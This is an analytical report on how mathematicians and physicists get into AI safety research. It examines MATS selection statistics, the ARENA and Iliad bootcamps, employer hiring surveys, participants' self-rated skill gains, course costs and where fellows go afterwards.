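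The evidence for this, which would be good news for mathematicians and physicists, is weak. The two sets of weights can be compared by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random selected applicant above a random rejected one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. MATS's weights had an AUC of 0.674 (95% interval 0.598 to 0.742), and the fitted weights had 0.710 (0.638 to 0.776). The intervals overlap heavily, and MATS tested the fitted weights on the same people it had used to find them, which inflates their AUC. Giving all five scores equal weight produced an AUC of 0.675, so the data show no clear difference between MATS's formula and a simple average.

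Both sets of weights were tested on the same applicants, so the difference between them could be real even though their intervals overlap. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* estimates that difference directly. Fitting the weights to the data raised the AUC by 0.046, but the interval, from −0.012 to 0.109, includes zero, so the improvement may not be real.

The individual weights are probably less reliable than the total score. People who are good at machine learning engineering are often good at software engineering too. When two scores are correlated, it is hard to tell from a regression which one mentors cared about, and the regression may overestimate one weight and underestimate the other. MATS mentions correlated scores as a possible reason for the negative coefficient. It gives no intervals for the individual weights.

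Missing data is another problem. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* counts 791 late-stage applicants on the empirical track, a larger group than the 600 or so chosen by score, and mentors ranked 147 of the 791. The regression needed all five scores for each person, so it left out 311 applicants. Mentors had ranked 26% of those left out (82 people), compared with 14% of those included. The fitted weights therefore describe the less successful part of the pool, and they might be different if everyone were included.

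The large weight on relevant research is easier to believe, since research skills ranked first both in MATS's judgment and in the fit. None of the other relevance multipliers MATS tried improved the AUC by more than 0.01. MATS concluded that its multipliers were essentially optimal, but the result could equally mean that the data don't show which multipliers are better. The highest value MATS tried for distant research was 0.70, so it didn't test whether a physics PhD should count almost in full.

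Physicists can change their relevance score by doing an alignment project and applying again. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. Among empirical applicants who reached mentors, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. Some returning applicants had presumably improved, but those who came close the first time also had more reason to reapply.

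### Mathematics counts most in interpretability

Combining all the mentors hides large differences between research areas. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* fits a separate regression for each of three areas: interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations (tests of what harm a model could do), and AI control and oversight. A positive coefficient means that applicants with a higher score were more likely to be ranked, if their other scores were equal.

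| Research area | Research × relevance | ML engineering | Software | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Interpretability | +0.81 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +1.16 | +0.21 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| AI control and oversight | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.49 | +0.15 | +0.46 |

In interpretability, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher multiplied an applicant's odds of being ranked by about 3.2, which would raise a 7% chance to about 19%. Mathematics had little effect in the other two areas. MATS's summary describes the effect in control research as strongly negative, but the number in the table is slightly positive.

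Machine learning engineering has a positive coefficient in all three areas, although it was negative in the combined regression. The samples differ because these regressions also include some applicants from other tracks, and MATS again gives no intervals. Still, the positive coefficients make it unlikely that mentors don't care about machine learning engineering. A safer conclusion is that mathematics helps a lot in interpretability and that some engineering probably helps in all three areas.

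These results depend on which mentors take part. After its winter 2023–24 program, MATS planned to make interpretability less dominant in its research and to screen more applicants for software engineering ability. If it offers fewer interpretability places, strong mathematics will help fewer applicants. The interpretability figures also exclude Neel Nanda, a prominent mentor in the area who selects his fellows separately.

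The theory track was no easier to enter than the empirical track, though it may seem the natural choice for a pure mathematician. Mentors ranked a larger share of theory applicants (75 of 687, or 10.9%) than of empirical applicants (147 of 1,683, or 8.7%), but a smaller share of theory applicants received offers (36, or 5.2%, compared with 107, or 6.4%). Some people applied to both tracks and are included in both counts.

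MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* suggests that the empirical formula is a poor guide to what theorists want. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, ranked six applicants, and it tended to rank those with lower scores higher (a correlation of −0.52). Six people are too few to draw a conclusion from, but theorists have no obvious reason to follow a formula that gives mathematics 7% of the weight.

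The closest thing to a breakdown by discipline is MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, which groups applicants by type of referee. Mentors ranked 9.7% of applicants with a referee from academic science outside AI, a group that includes much more than mathematics and physics. They ranked 11.3% of those with a referee from academic AI and 19.6% of those with one from an AI safety organization. Having a referee from another science instead of academic AI was only a small disadvantage. Knowing someone in AI safety made a much larger difference, although people who do are also more likely to have worked on the field's problems.

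On technical skills, MATS advises applicants to improve their machine learning and software engineering. That is sensible for someone who wants to work on AI control, but a mathematician interested in interpretability may gain more from a small research project on neural networks, which would provide relevant research experience and some engineering practice.

### Selection and later performance

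Mentors might be wrong about what makes a good fellow. MATS can check this only for earlier cohorts, because the summer 2026 fellows had barely started when MATS did the analysis. Mentors rated the earlier fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares these ratings with applicants' results on a standard coding test.

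| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows compared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.0 | 0.709 | −0.106 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.703 | −0.184 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.783 | +0.022 | 71 |

Applicants with higher coding scores were more likely to be admitted, but among admitted fellows, higher scores didn't go with higher ratings. A rough average across the three cohorts puts the correlation between coding scores and overall ratings at about −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.06, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely among admitted fellows. The correlations with ratings of research execution alone were similar, at −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04.

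MATS concludes that it should drop the coding test or give it less weight. But mentors rated only people who got in, and someone who got in with a low coding score probably made up for it with other strengths, such as a good research record. Reviewers also saw the coding scores, which partly explains why the test predicted admission. The results should reassure a physicist whose code is adequate but not impressive, though they don't show how someone who can barely program would have done.

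MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses several parts of the application together, including education, experience and the coding test, to predict the ratings. These explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. The summary gives the figure as less than 25%, which is wrong for two of the three.

Even the correct figures overstate how well the features predict performance, because a regression with many inputs and few people fits some of the noise. The models for the last two cohorts used about nine features for 67 and 55 fellows. Nine features unrelated to performance would explain about 14% and 17% of the variation on average. The first cohort's 8% is roughly what five unrelated features would explain by chance.

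The research record seems to have been the most useful part of the application. In the last two cohorts, reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation by themselves explained 16% and 18% of the variation in ratings. Counts of the skills a language model found in each résumé explained only 5% and 6%. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* also finds that the reviewers' publication score was the best single predictor of whether those fellows later published. People who already publish may keep doing so whatever MATS teaches them.

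The ratings are also a crude measure of performance. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four marks. A mentor who thought well of a fellow tended to mark them highly on everything, so the ratings provide little evidence about which particular skill mattered.

An outside test is less encouraging for mathematicians. Anthropic and OpenAI ran one MATS research stream together and gave some applicants a five-hour research engineering task. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the results of the 87 people who completed it with MATS's scores for them. The total score had almost no correlation with the task result (0.05). The mathematics score had an AUC of 0.337 for finishing in the top half, which means that when one person from the top half is paired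 with one from the bottom half, the person from the bottom half has the higher mathematics score about two times in three.

Selection could have produced part of this pattern. If weaker engineers needed excellent mathematics to reach the test, a high mathematics score would partly indicate weak engineering among those who took it. The correlation between mathematics scores and test results was only −0.17, and its interval included zero. These results are not evidence that mathematicians make bad engineers or that mathematical skill can replace engineering practice.

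A test of research judgment may suit outsiders better. MATS gave 393 late-stage applicants a fictional research scenario. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the test results predicted mentors' choices about as well as the scoring formula did (AUC 0.634 versus 0.624). The test and formula scores were almost uncorrelated, so the test measured something the formula missed. It hasn't yet been possible to check whether people who did well on the test became better fellows.

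With predictions this uncertain, a strict cutoff could exclude good people. MATS recommends a cutoff at around the 30th to 40th percentile of late-stage applicants because, it says, mentors almost never rank anyone below that. The table in MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradicts this, showing that mentors ranked 19% of applicants in the lowest tenth and 7%, 30% and 2% in the next three tenths. A cutoff at the 40th percentile would have removed about 33 of the 130 ranked applicants. Some of them had reached mentors by special routes, including Nanda's own training. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of his trainees fell short in the general scoring but mentors still ranked eight of them, mostly through his separate process.

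MATS has since changed its tests but kept a coding assessment. Applicants for its winter 2027 cohort take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who advance on the empirical track may also have to take assessments of research taste and technical implementation, with three to five hours for the coding part.

One applicant accepted to MATS for autumn 2026 had studied mathematics and computer science and listed no machine learning experience on their résumé. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, they report scoring 435 out of 600 on that round's coding test, which seemed low compared with other people's scores online. Eight of the nine streams they applied to rejected them, but OpenAI's safety team accepted them. They thought their essay was the main reason they got an interview. They already had coding experience, since they were doing a software internship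 at a well-known company, and they had three research papers, two of them in mathematics.

### Two bootcamps with different entry requirements

ARENA and Iliad select for almost opposite strengths. ARENA applicants complete a form, a coding assessment and an online interview, and they need good Python but only some mathematics. ARENA also looks for people who care about AI safety and can explain how the course would help them contribute. It expected to accept about 30 people for its October 2026 round.

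Iliad mainly looks for mathematical expertise, though research experience, general competence and motivation also count. In April 2026 it admitted 16 of 40 applicants, a rate of 40%, compared with 5.7% for MATS. The gap in rates doesn't measure the gap in standards, because Iliad's course was new and its emphasis on mathematics probably discouraged many of the engineers who apply to MATS. Iliad warned that later rounds could be more competitive.

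The invented physicist, with 9 for mathematics and 4 for software, would be a natural candidate for Iliad but might fail ARENA's coding assessment. The engineer, with 8 for software and 5 for mathematics, would suit ARENA but might not get into Iliad. Both courses' selection criteria make sense given what they teach. Iliad's first students finished too recently to show whether mathematical strength also predicts good alignment research.

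## What employers say they need

Fitted selection weights suggest that some mentors value mathematics highly when they choose fellows for a few months of supervised research. Employers may want something different, because they pay and manage the people they choose for much longer. Since 2024, five groups have interviewed employers about what they need. None sorted the answers by academic discipline, so the results concern everyone who wants to work in AI safety, and readers can only infer what they mean for mathematicians and physicists.

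In 2024, yams (an online username), Jones and colleagues interviewed researchers, leaders and funders on behalf of MATS. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) covers people who run organizations in the field. John Teichman of MATS did a second round of interviews late that year. BlueDot, which runs free introductory courses, spoke with hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. Kairos and Constellation, which both run training programs, drew on conversations with senior leaders and on their own hiring experience.

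| Study | Date | Sample | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| yams and colleagues | Winter and spring 2024 | 31 people | Anonymous interviews of 30 to 120 minutes |
| 80,000 Hours | Published September 2025 | 38 leaders | Survey |
| MATS | October to December 2025 | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | Interviews, all by one person |
| BlueDot | Undated, probably 2026 | More than ten hiring managers | Conversations |
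| Kairos and Constellation | Six months to April 2026 | About 30 senior leaders | Conversations |

The samples are small and probably overlap, because the field has few organizations to ask. Five similar answers are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the samples were independent. The studies also report general impressions rather than counts, so a "strong preference" could be the view of 13 of 23 interviewees or of 22.

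All five groups train or advise job-seekers, which gives them a reason to find that employers need what they offer. BlueDot, for example, concludes that capable people mostly lack context on AI safety, then recommends its own 30-hour course. BlueDot's courses came first among the training steps that leaders recommended to 80,000 Hours, which gives this recommendation some outside support.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

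The interviewers in 2024 divided researchers into three types. *Connectors* develop new lines of research by linking theory to experiments. *Iterators* run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. *Amplifiers* understand the research well enough to do some of it, but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating. The interviewers gave Alex Turner, who moved from whiteboard theory toward experiments, as one example of a connector, and Ethan Perez as the main example of an iterator.

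Employers mostly wanted iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies had long lists of experiments to run. Organizations with fewer than 10 staff also put iterators first, while those with 10 to 30 staff put amplifiers ahead of them. Small organizations had little use for more connectors because most had formed around one founder's idea. One interviewee, asked about hiring another person with big ideas, said they "would have to be really good" ideas.

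These types don't correspond neatly to degrees. Most connectors can design and run experiments, so a mathematician who only proves theorems has half of what the role requires. To identify iterators, yams and colleagues suggest comparing how many papers or code contributions of similar quality postdocs have produced in the same time. A computational physicist may do well on that test, but a pure mathematician will often have fewer papers and little code, and could look weak regardless of ability.

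The authors thought that an iterator from another field might need six months or more of extra training. They considered it nearly impossible to hire a connector from outside the field, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by spending a lot of time doing it with others. They also saw few openings for theorists whose work didn't build on current AI methods. Someone who left a mathematics department with an original theory of alignment would therefore have had trouble finding an employer in 2024, even if the theory was good.

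One reader objected that asking existing organizations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Connectors often start organizations, and the interviews couldn't include employers that didn't exist yet, so the results are better evidence of who could get a job in 2024 than of which researchers the field most needed.

Another reader expected diminishing returns from more iterators, but one author argued in reply that a huge backlog of experiments remained. The author quoted a line that former physicists in the field attribute to Paul Dirac, about a time when "second-rate physicists could do first-rate work". This is more encouraging for physicists who are happy to run fairly routine experiments than for those who want to work on theory.

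By late 2025, employers still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organizations MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the experimental work. Planning a career around this forecast would be risky. A reader who asked how well the 2024 findings had held up was told that nobody had formally checked, and the 2024 interviewees had also disagreed about what the field would need later.

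### Many fellows, few supervisors

The main complaint in the late 2025 interviews was a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so organizations look for people who need very little supervision. They also want what researchers call *research taste*, the ability to find a promising question, keep the project to a sensible size and decide what to do first. A doctorate in mathematics or physics gives some practice in this, but skill at choosing problems in a field like topology may not carry over to alignment.

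Employers also told BlueDot they wanted people who could lead work independently. BlueDot's profile of a research lead describes a recognized expert who can take a project from the first question to publication. Because few people have five years of experience in AI safety, employers also consider candidates with strong records on similar projects outside the field, if they have thought seriously about AI risk. That should help an established physicist more than a new graduate. But BlueDot built its profiles by combining answers from several organizations, and it doesn't report whether any of them had hired such a person.

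Mathematicians and physicists may find it hard to use their academic reputation to get alignment jobs. Employers told MATS that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them, or a recommendation from a trusted colleague. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS's selection records suggest the same. The leaders who answered 80,000 Hours also advised people to publish their projects and writing, which lets a mathematician with no contacts in the field show employers some work.

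Employers seem more open to newcomers in the 80,000 Hours survey than in the interviews. Several leaders thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach a talented person enough about AI to be hired, but they excluded technical research, the work most of these programs prepare mathematicians and physicists for. The hardest people to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. The published results don't mention mathematics or physics.

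Meanwhile, the supply of junior researchers has grown quickly. Kairos and Constellation expected more than 20 research fellowships to train a combined 2,000 to 2,500 technical and policy fellows in 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing on hiring in the field, gives the same figure. It also reports, based on its author's then-unpublished data, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Acceptance rates vary widely, and both MATS and Iliad accepted a larger share in 2026.

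Kairos and Constellation put the number of existing researchers at a few thousand. As an illustration, suppose there are 3,000, and 1,000 of the year's fellows want research jobs. Hiring them all would increase the workforce by a third in one year. If each senior researcher could take on two newcomers, the field would need 500 senior researchers with time to supervise them. The total number of fellows may count some people twice, since they may attend two fellowships in a year. Still, the example shows how employers can be short of staff while having far more applicants than they can supervise.

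An acceptance rate of 3% also makes entry look harder than it is for people who apply widely. If someone applied to five such programs and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one offer would be

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%.

The average chance would be lower in practice, because programs tend to want the same people. Selection is also partly luck. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that reviewers with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. Some fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that every place went to an outstanding candidate.

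Some employers told MATS that a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. A short trial would probably suit someone who already codes well, while a mathematician still learning to run experiments might need longer to show what they can do.

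Kairos and Constellation disagree with MATS about where the shortage is worst. They say a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for a program manager or similar generalist often attracts five or fewer. They published this alongside an advertisement for their own generalist residency, so they had an interest in the conclusion. Both accounts could be right if most of the qualified research applicants are junior.

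Job advertisements offer a partial check, because an employer who advertises has usually decided to hire someone. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), whose author also wrote the review, counts the skill labels on AI safety and security vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board from March 2023 to March 2026. The board labeled 43% of vacancies with research and 21% with software engineering, and about 10% with both. It has no label for mathematics or physics.

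| Employer | Vacancies | Research | Software engineering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large AI companies | 645 | 37% | 39% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 54% | 33% |
| All employers | 3,654 | 43% | 21% |

The vacancies also suggest that "leadership" can mean two different jobs. Among 349 posts with titles such as director or head, 52% had the management label and only 9% had the research label. A physicist who has run a laboratory has some of the right experience for these posts, but even an excellent mathematician may have no advantage in applying for them after always working alone. However, the job board misses positions that employers fill privately, which probably include many senior research posts.

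### What automation changes

MATS found that some teams at the large AI companies had completely changed how they worked within three years and were moving toward AI agents that build whole software features. Experienced engineers benefited most because they noticed when the generated code was badly designed. Junior engineers often accepted badly designed code, and someone had to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

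Automation can also help people who are weak at programming. According to the program notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 podcast with Ryan Kidd of MATS, AI coding agents are starting to lower the engineering barrier to AI research. However, MATS's interviews suggest that the hiring bar is rising. A mathematician might therefore get a first experiment running sooner but face employers who expect more.

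Supervising students may prove useful preparation for alignment research. In April 2026, Timaeus, a research organization of about 20 people that applies singular learning theory to alignment, advertised several posts. It said its main bottleneck had shifted from carrying out research to checking and directing the work of AI assistants. It compared this to supervising graduate students, which includes judging other people's work and spotting the parts most likely to be wrong. Timaeus was therefore especially interested in applicants who had supervised students, as many academics in mathematics and physics have.

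Some engineering jobs will stay out of reach for most newcomers. The large AI companies separate safety research from building safety methods into their products. The product work requires years of experience with large software systems, and the companies usually fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. According to MATS's interviewees, people can't learn this work outside such a company, even at a bootcamp.

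### Who hires theorists

A few organizations look for mathematicians and physicists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that most of its successful candidates have a strong theoretical background, for example in mathematics, physics or computer science. It doesn't require machine learning experience. In an earlier hiring round, ARC said its attempt to analyze neural networks with a formal kind of heuristic reasoning had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so it would consider people who had never worked on alignment. Most of its staff start as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, and the requirements for starting in a permanent post are much higher.

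Timaeus's advertisement included a profile for theorists, who needed a graduate degree in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science. They had to be comfortable proving theorems and able to connect them to predictions about real systems, but programming experience was only a plus. Another profile was for people with expertise in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that many computational physicists already use to draw random samples from complicated probability distributions. Timaeus didn't expect applicants to know singular learning theory in depth. But it was hiring only three research scientists across all its profiles, far fewer than the number of people who received offers on MATS's theory track for summer 2026.

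Government money has created some further openings. *Research Manager Alignment* (2025), a job advertisement from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists complexity theorists and game theorists among the people the manager would supervise. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025), the institute's chief scientist, described a new £15 million research fund that August. One of its main aims was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other areas of theory to work on safety, including people new to the subject. Timaeus was also starting a program for tenured faculty who wanted to do such work without giving up their posts.

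Even employers and mentors who want theorists ask for more than mathematics. MATS says strong candidates for its theory track come from mathematics, theoretical physics and several other fields, but it cares more about written evidence that they can do difficult formal work. Abram Demski, who supervises fellows in agent foundations, judges applicants roughly by their mathematical skill multiplied by their philosophical skill, so someone moderately good at both can rank above an excellent mathematician who is weak in philosophy. He thinks a mathematician without philosophical skill may struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are worth studying.

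## What participants report before and after a course

Employers mostly want people who can run experiments, and many mathematicians and physicists have to learn how. ARENA, the best-documented attempt to teach this quickly, surveys its participants shortly before the course and again on the last day. They rate their own skills from 1 (a complete beginner) to 10 (a complete expert). The fifth round included people from pure mathematics and the eighth included people from particle physics, but ARENA's published averages combine their answers with everyone else's.

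### Higher ratings in every subject

ARENA's seventh round, in January and February 2026, had 29 participants. Seven held or were pursuing doctorates in technical fields, and seven had at least a year's experience as software engineers. Others included full-time students and three people already doing AI safety research. Participants' average ratings of their own skill rose from 3.7 before the course to 7.0 after it in mechanistic interpretability, from 4.0 to 7.0 in reinforcement learning, and from 4.5 to 7.9 in evaluations.

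| Round | People | With or pursuing doctorates | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Estimated weeks to learn it alone |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|---:|
| ARENA 4.0, autumn 2024 | 33 | 4 | 5.6 out of 7 (end only) | 5.4 out of 7 (end only) | 6.0 out of 7 (end only) | 10.2 |
| ARENA 5.0, spring 2025 | 28 | 11 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.9 → 7.5 | 9.3 |
| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 7 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 10.8 |
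| ARENA 7.0, early 2026 | 29 | 7 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 9.4 |
| ARENA 8.0, May and June 2026 | 26 | 12 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 9.6 |

ARENA asked participants about their skills only at the end of its fourth round, so that round's figures don't measure improvement. In every later round, the average gain in each subject was between 2.4 and 3.6 points.

ARENA called the seventh round's results the best since its current staff took over, but averages for such small groups vary a lot by chance. Suppose individual gains have a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between the average gains of 29 people and 27 people then has a standard error of

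2 × √(1/29 + 1/27) ≈ 0.53,

so two equally good rounds could easily differ by a point. The seventh round's gain in interpretability was only 0.9 points larger than the sixth's.

### What a rating of 7 means

The participants almost certainly learned a lot. Few people would pick up reinforcement learning in five weeks without studying it, so the lack of a control group (similar people who didn't take the course) matters less here than it would for something that often improves on its own, such as a cold. It is harder to say how much they learned, because the surveys measured confidence rather than test performance.

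The self-ratings are hard to interpret. Before the seventh round, participants gave themselves 4.0 for reinforcement learning as a whole but 6.1 for building a DQN agent, a program that uses a neural network to estimate how good each action is. Building one requires much of what the week teaches, so the large gap is odd. Participants may have rated themselves lower on the broad question because they were aware of how much they hadn't studied.

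People's standards also change as they learn. A mathematician might rate her interpretability skills at 4, then discover during the course how much there is to know. At the end, she might rate herself at 6 but think she had started at 2. The surveys would show a gain of 2 points, although by her later standard it was 4. Some participants in the sixth round told ARENA that their ratings might have understated their progress for this reason.

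ARENA then began asking participants how accurate their first ratings had been. In the seventh round, roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. In the eighth, most said about right, a significant minority said too low, and two said too high. The surveys overstate improvement for participants who first rated themselves too low and understate it for those who rated themselves too high. ARENA could estimate the size of this error by asking participants on the last day to rate their starting skills again.

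The eighth round is the most relevant to academics, since it had the highest share of doctoral students and graduates, and only four participants had worked as software engineers for more than a year. The group's confidence in building a DQN agent rose by 4.6 points, from 3.3 to 7.9. The seventh round, which had more engineers, rose by 3.2 points, from 6.1 to 9.3, but it could have gained at most 3.9. The eighth round therefore gained more points, while the seventh achieved more of its possible gain (82%, compared with 69%). ARENA suspects that doctoral students from outside the field were especially aware of what they didn't know, which would mean that their low starting scores partly reflect modesty.

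Ratings can rise even when people don't finish the material. In the eighth round, the average rating in interpretability rose by 2.7 points, although some people got through only about half of that week's exercises.

Iliad's students could provide better evidence about mathematicians and physicists, but so far Iliad has summarized the feedback from its April 2026 cohort without giving numbers. Some participants complained about the teaching and topics, but they largely thought the course offered something hard to find elsewhere. That is plausible, since few courses cover both singular learning theory and agent foundations in a month, but it doesn't show how much participants learned.

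### Four weeks or nine

ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone. In the seventh round, the average estimates were 1.6 weeks for the fundamentals, 3.2 for transformers and interpretability, 3.0 for reinforcement learning and 1.6 for evaluations. These add up to 9.4 weeks, and ARENA taught the material in four, so if the estimates are right, the course saved participants about five weeks on average.

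Participants can only guess how long the material would have taken them to learn alone, because they chose to take the course instead. ARENA's materials are free online, so people who study happily alone have less reason to apply. Those who do apply probably find solitary study harder than other people with the same ability. They also give their estimates after a month with teaching assistants on hand. Some may remember how often they got stuck and overestimate the time, while others may find the material easy by then and underestimate it.

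The differences between subjects are probably more reliable than the total, because they barely change from round to round. Participants have always estimated 1.3 to 1.6 weeks for evaluations, not much longer than the taught week, and around three weeks for reinforcement learning. A physicist with little time for courses could therefore learn evaluations on their own and look for help with reinforcement learning.

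The estimate for interpretability has been less stable. It fell from 3.2 weeks in the seventh round to 2.4 in the eighth, even though ARENA had added material. Some participants may have estimated only for the part they had covered. AI assistants may also have made studying alone faster.

One participant in the eighth round told ARENA that the course hadn't taught them the material much faster than they could have taught themselves, but had "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". If many others feel the same, the number of people who finish studying alone matters more than how long it takes them.

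### Who finishes alone

Nobody seems to have counted how many people start ARENA's curriculum alone and finish it. The nearest figure comes from TARA, the part-time version of the course, which first ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met on Saturdays from 9:30 to 5:00 and covered about one day of ARENA's curriculum each week. They also studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week outside the sessions, not counting the three project weeks at the end.

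Nineteen of TARA's 21 participants finished. TARA asked those 19 how likely they would have been to finish ARENA's curriculum on their own, and their average answer was 41.8%. Nine of them put their chance at 30% or lower. If these estimates are accurate, about eight of the 19 would have finished alone (0.418 × 19 ≈ 7.9), so TARA produced about eleven extra finishers.

But finishing TARA was easier than finishing ARENA's whole curriculum. TARA left out reinforcement learning, and participants could finish by completing a project and attending only ten of the 14 sessions. Its organizers estimated that the full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at the same pace. More than eight people might have managed the shorter version alone. However, people often overestimate how well they will stick to a plan, so even 41.8% could be too high.

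TARA also asked each participant for a deposit of A$150 and paid back A$165 to those who finished. Someone studying alone could make the same arrangement with a friend, so part of TARA's success may not require a course.

Other taught courses have similar completion rates. In ARENA's eighth round, 26 of 27 people finished. Outside alignment research, Leaf reports that 87% of the 368 teenagers on its five-week online courses earned certificates, which required at least 25 hours of work. All three programs select their students, and Leaf chose its 368 from 3,901 applicants, so these rates partly reflect whom they admitted.

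Some people evidently manage to work through a course alone. Leon Lang, a doctoral student who has also worked on abstract information theory, published a guide called *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*. But people who give up rarely write guides, so examples like this don't show how often people succeed.

Finishing the course may also be the wrong goal for someone studying alone. A physicist who does the interpretability exercises and then skips the rest to start a research project would count as a dropout, even though relevant research is what mentors and employers value most. ARENA plans to add user accounts and progress trackers to its learning website. It could then count how many people stop and where, and ask them whether they gave up or moved on to something better.

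### What the courses cost

A reader of ARENA's report on its fourth round objected that it left out cost, making it impossible to compare ARENA with other programs. The reader also disputed ARENA's claim that the course was a comparatively low-cost way to find out whether alignment engineering suits someone. Two of the 33 participants had become less sure that AI safety was right for them, and the reader thought they could have learned this more cheaply at a hackathon than in five weeks with all expenses paid.

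ARENA replied that its course was among the most cost-effective technical programs in AI safety. It argued that it selected very able people, that each extra participant cost little because it paid no stipends, and that most of the group already had jobs in the field or were looking for them. It added that a hackathon gives people some initial exposure, while ARENA gives them four weeks of training. The reply still gave no cost figure, and the argument about able people is weak because it describes a selection effect.

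Another reader found a public grant of £245,895 and asked whether it had paid for this round. If it covered the whole cost and nothing else, ARENA spent about £7,450 per participant. Participants thought they would have needed 10.2 weeks alone, so the four taught weeks saved them 6.2 weeks each. The cost per week saved was then

£245,895 / (33 × 6.2) ≈ £1,200.

That equals a salary of about £62,000 a year, so the course would have cost about as much as the working time it saved was worth. It would be better value if many participants would never have finished alone.

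TARA cost A$899 per participant, or roughly £430. Volunteers did much of the work, and the venues were free. In TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, an organizer acknowledged that the cost would otherwise have been much higher, but thought the format was 5 to 15 times cheaper than in-person fellowships. If TARA produced eleven extra finishers, each cost about A$1,700. They learned less than ARENA's participants, so the two programs' costs aren't directly comparable.

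### A lottery among near-equals

ARENA has enough applicants to admit some by lottery. It received 571 applications for about 30 places in its eighth round, and the selectors can't have had strong reasons for every choice near the cutoff. They could admit the 15 strongest applicants as usual, then fill the other 15 places by lottery from the next 30. Those who missed out would get the free materials and study however they liked, including on another course.

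Both groups would take the same test about ten weeks after the start, which should be enough time for most people studying alone, and again a year later. They might have to find the fault in a program that gives every state of a balancing pole the same value, or reproduce a small interpretability result. The graders shouldn't know who attended the course. ARENA should pay everyone to take the test, to reduce response bias among the people it turned away.

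Even a small lottery could check the guesses of TARA's participants. If 90% of people finish a taught course and 42% finish the same material alone, a comparison with about 15 people in each group would detect the difference roughly four times out of five. Smaller effects on test scores would take longer to find. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16/d²,

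where d is the expected difference in standard deviations. To detect half a standard deviation, ARENA would need 64 people in each group. With 15 per group in each round, that would take five rounds, or less than two years at three rounds a year.

Some organizers may feel uneasy about leaving a person's place to chance. A waiting list would avoid turning anyone away. Half of the near-equal applicants would attend the current round and the other half the next one, and everyone would take the test before the second group starts. This should be practical, since ARENA already lets some people defer, and its seventh round included four people who had impressed the selectors in earlier rounds but couldn't attend then. However, a waiting list can measure only short-term gains in skill, because both groups will have taken the course after a few months.

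A lottery at Iliad would give better evidence about mathematicians and physicists specifically than one at ARENA. Iliad scheduled four Intensives between August and November 2026, and applicants who lost the lottery could study its published materials at home. ARENA would have to record every applicant's degree subject and combine many rounds before it had enough mathematicians to compare.

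## Where participants go afterwards

People who learn to train and study neural networks may still never do alignment research, so several groups have counted where participants went after their programs. None of these counts had a comparison group or separated mathematicians and physicists from other participants.

AI Safety Camp's organizers commissioned an evaluation from the research firm Arb, in which Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 former participants and estimated that 5–10% plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs and later contacted fellows who had stayed on for a four-month extension. It surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. Christopher Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* ARENA asks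 its participants about jobs on the last day, and Anthropic has published the share of its fellows whom it later hired.

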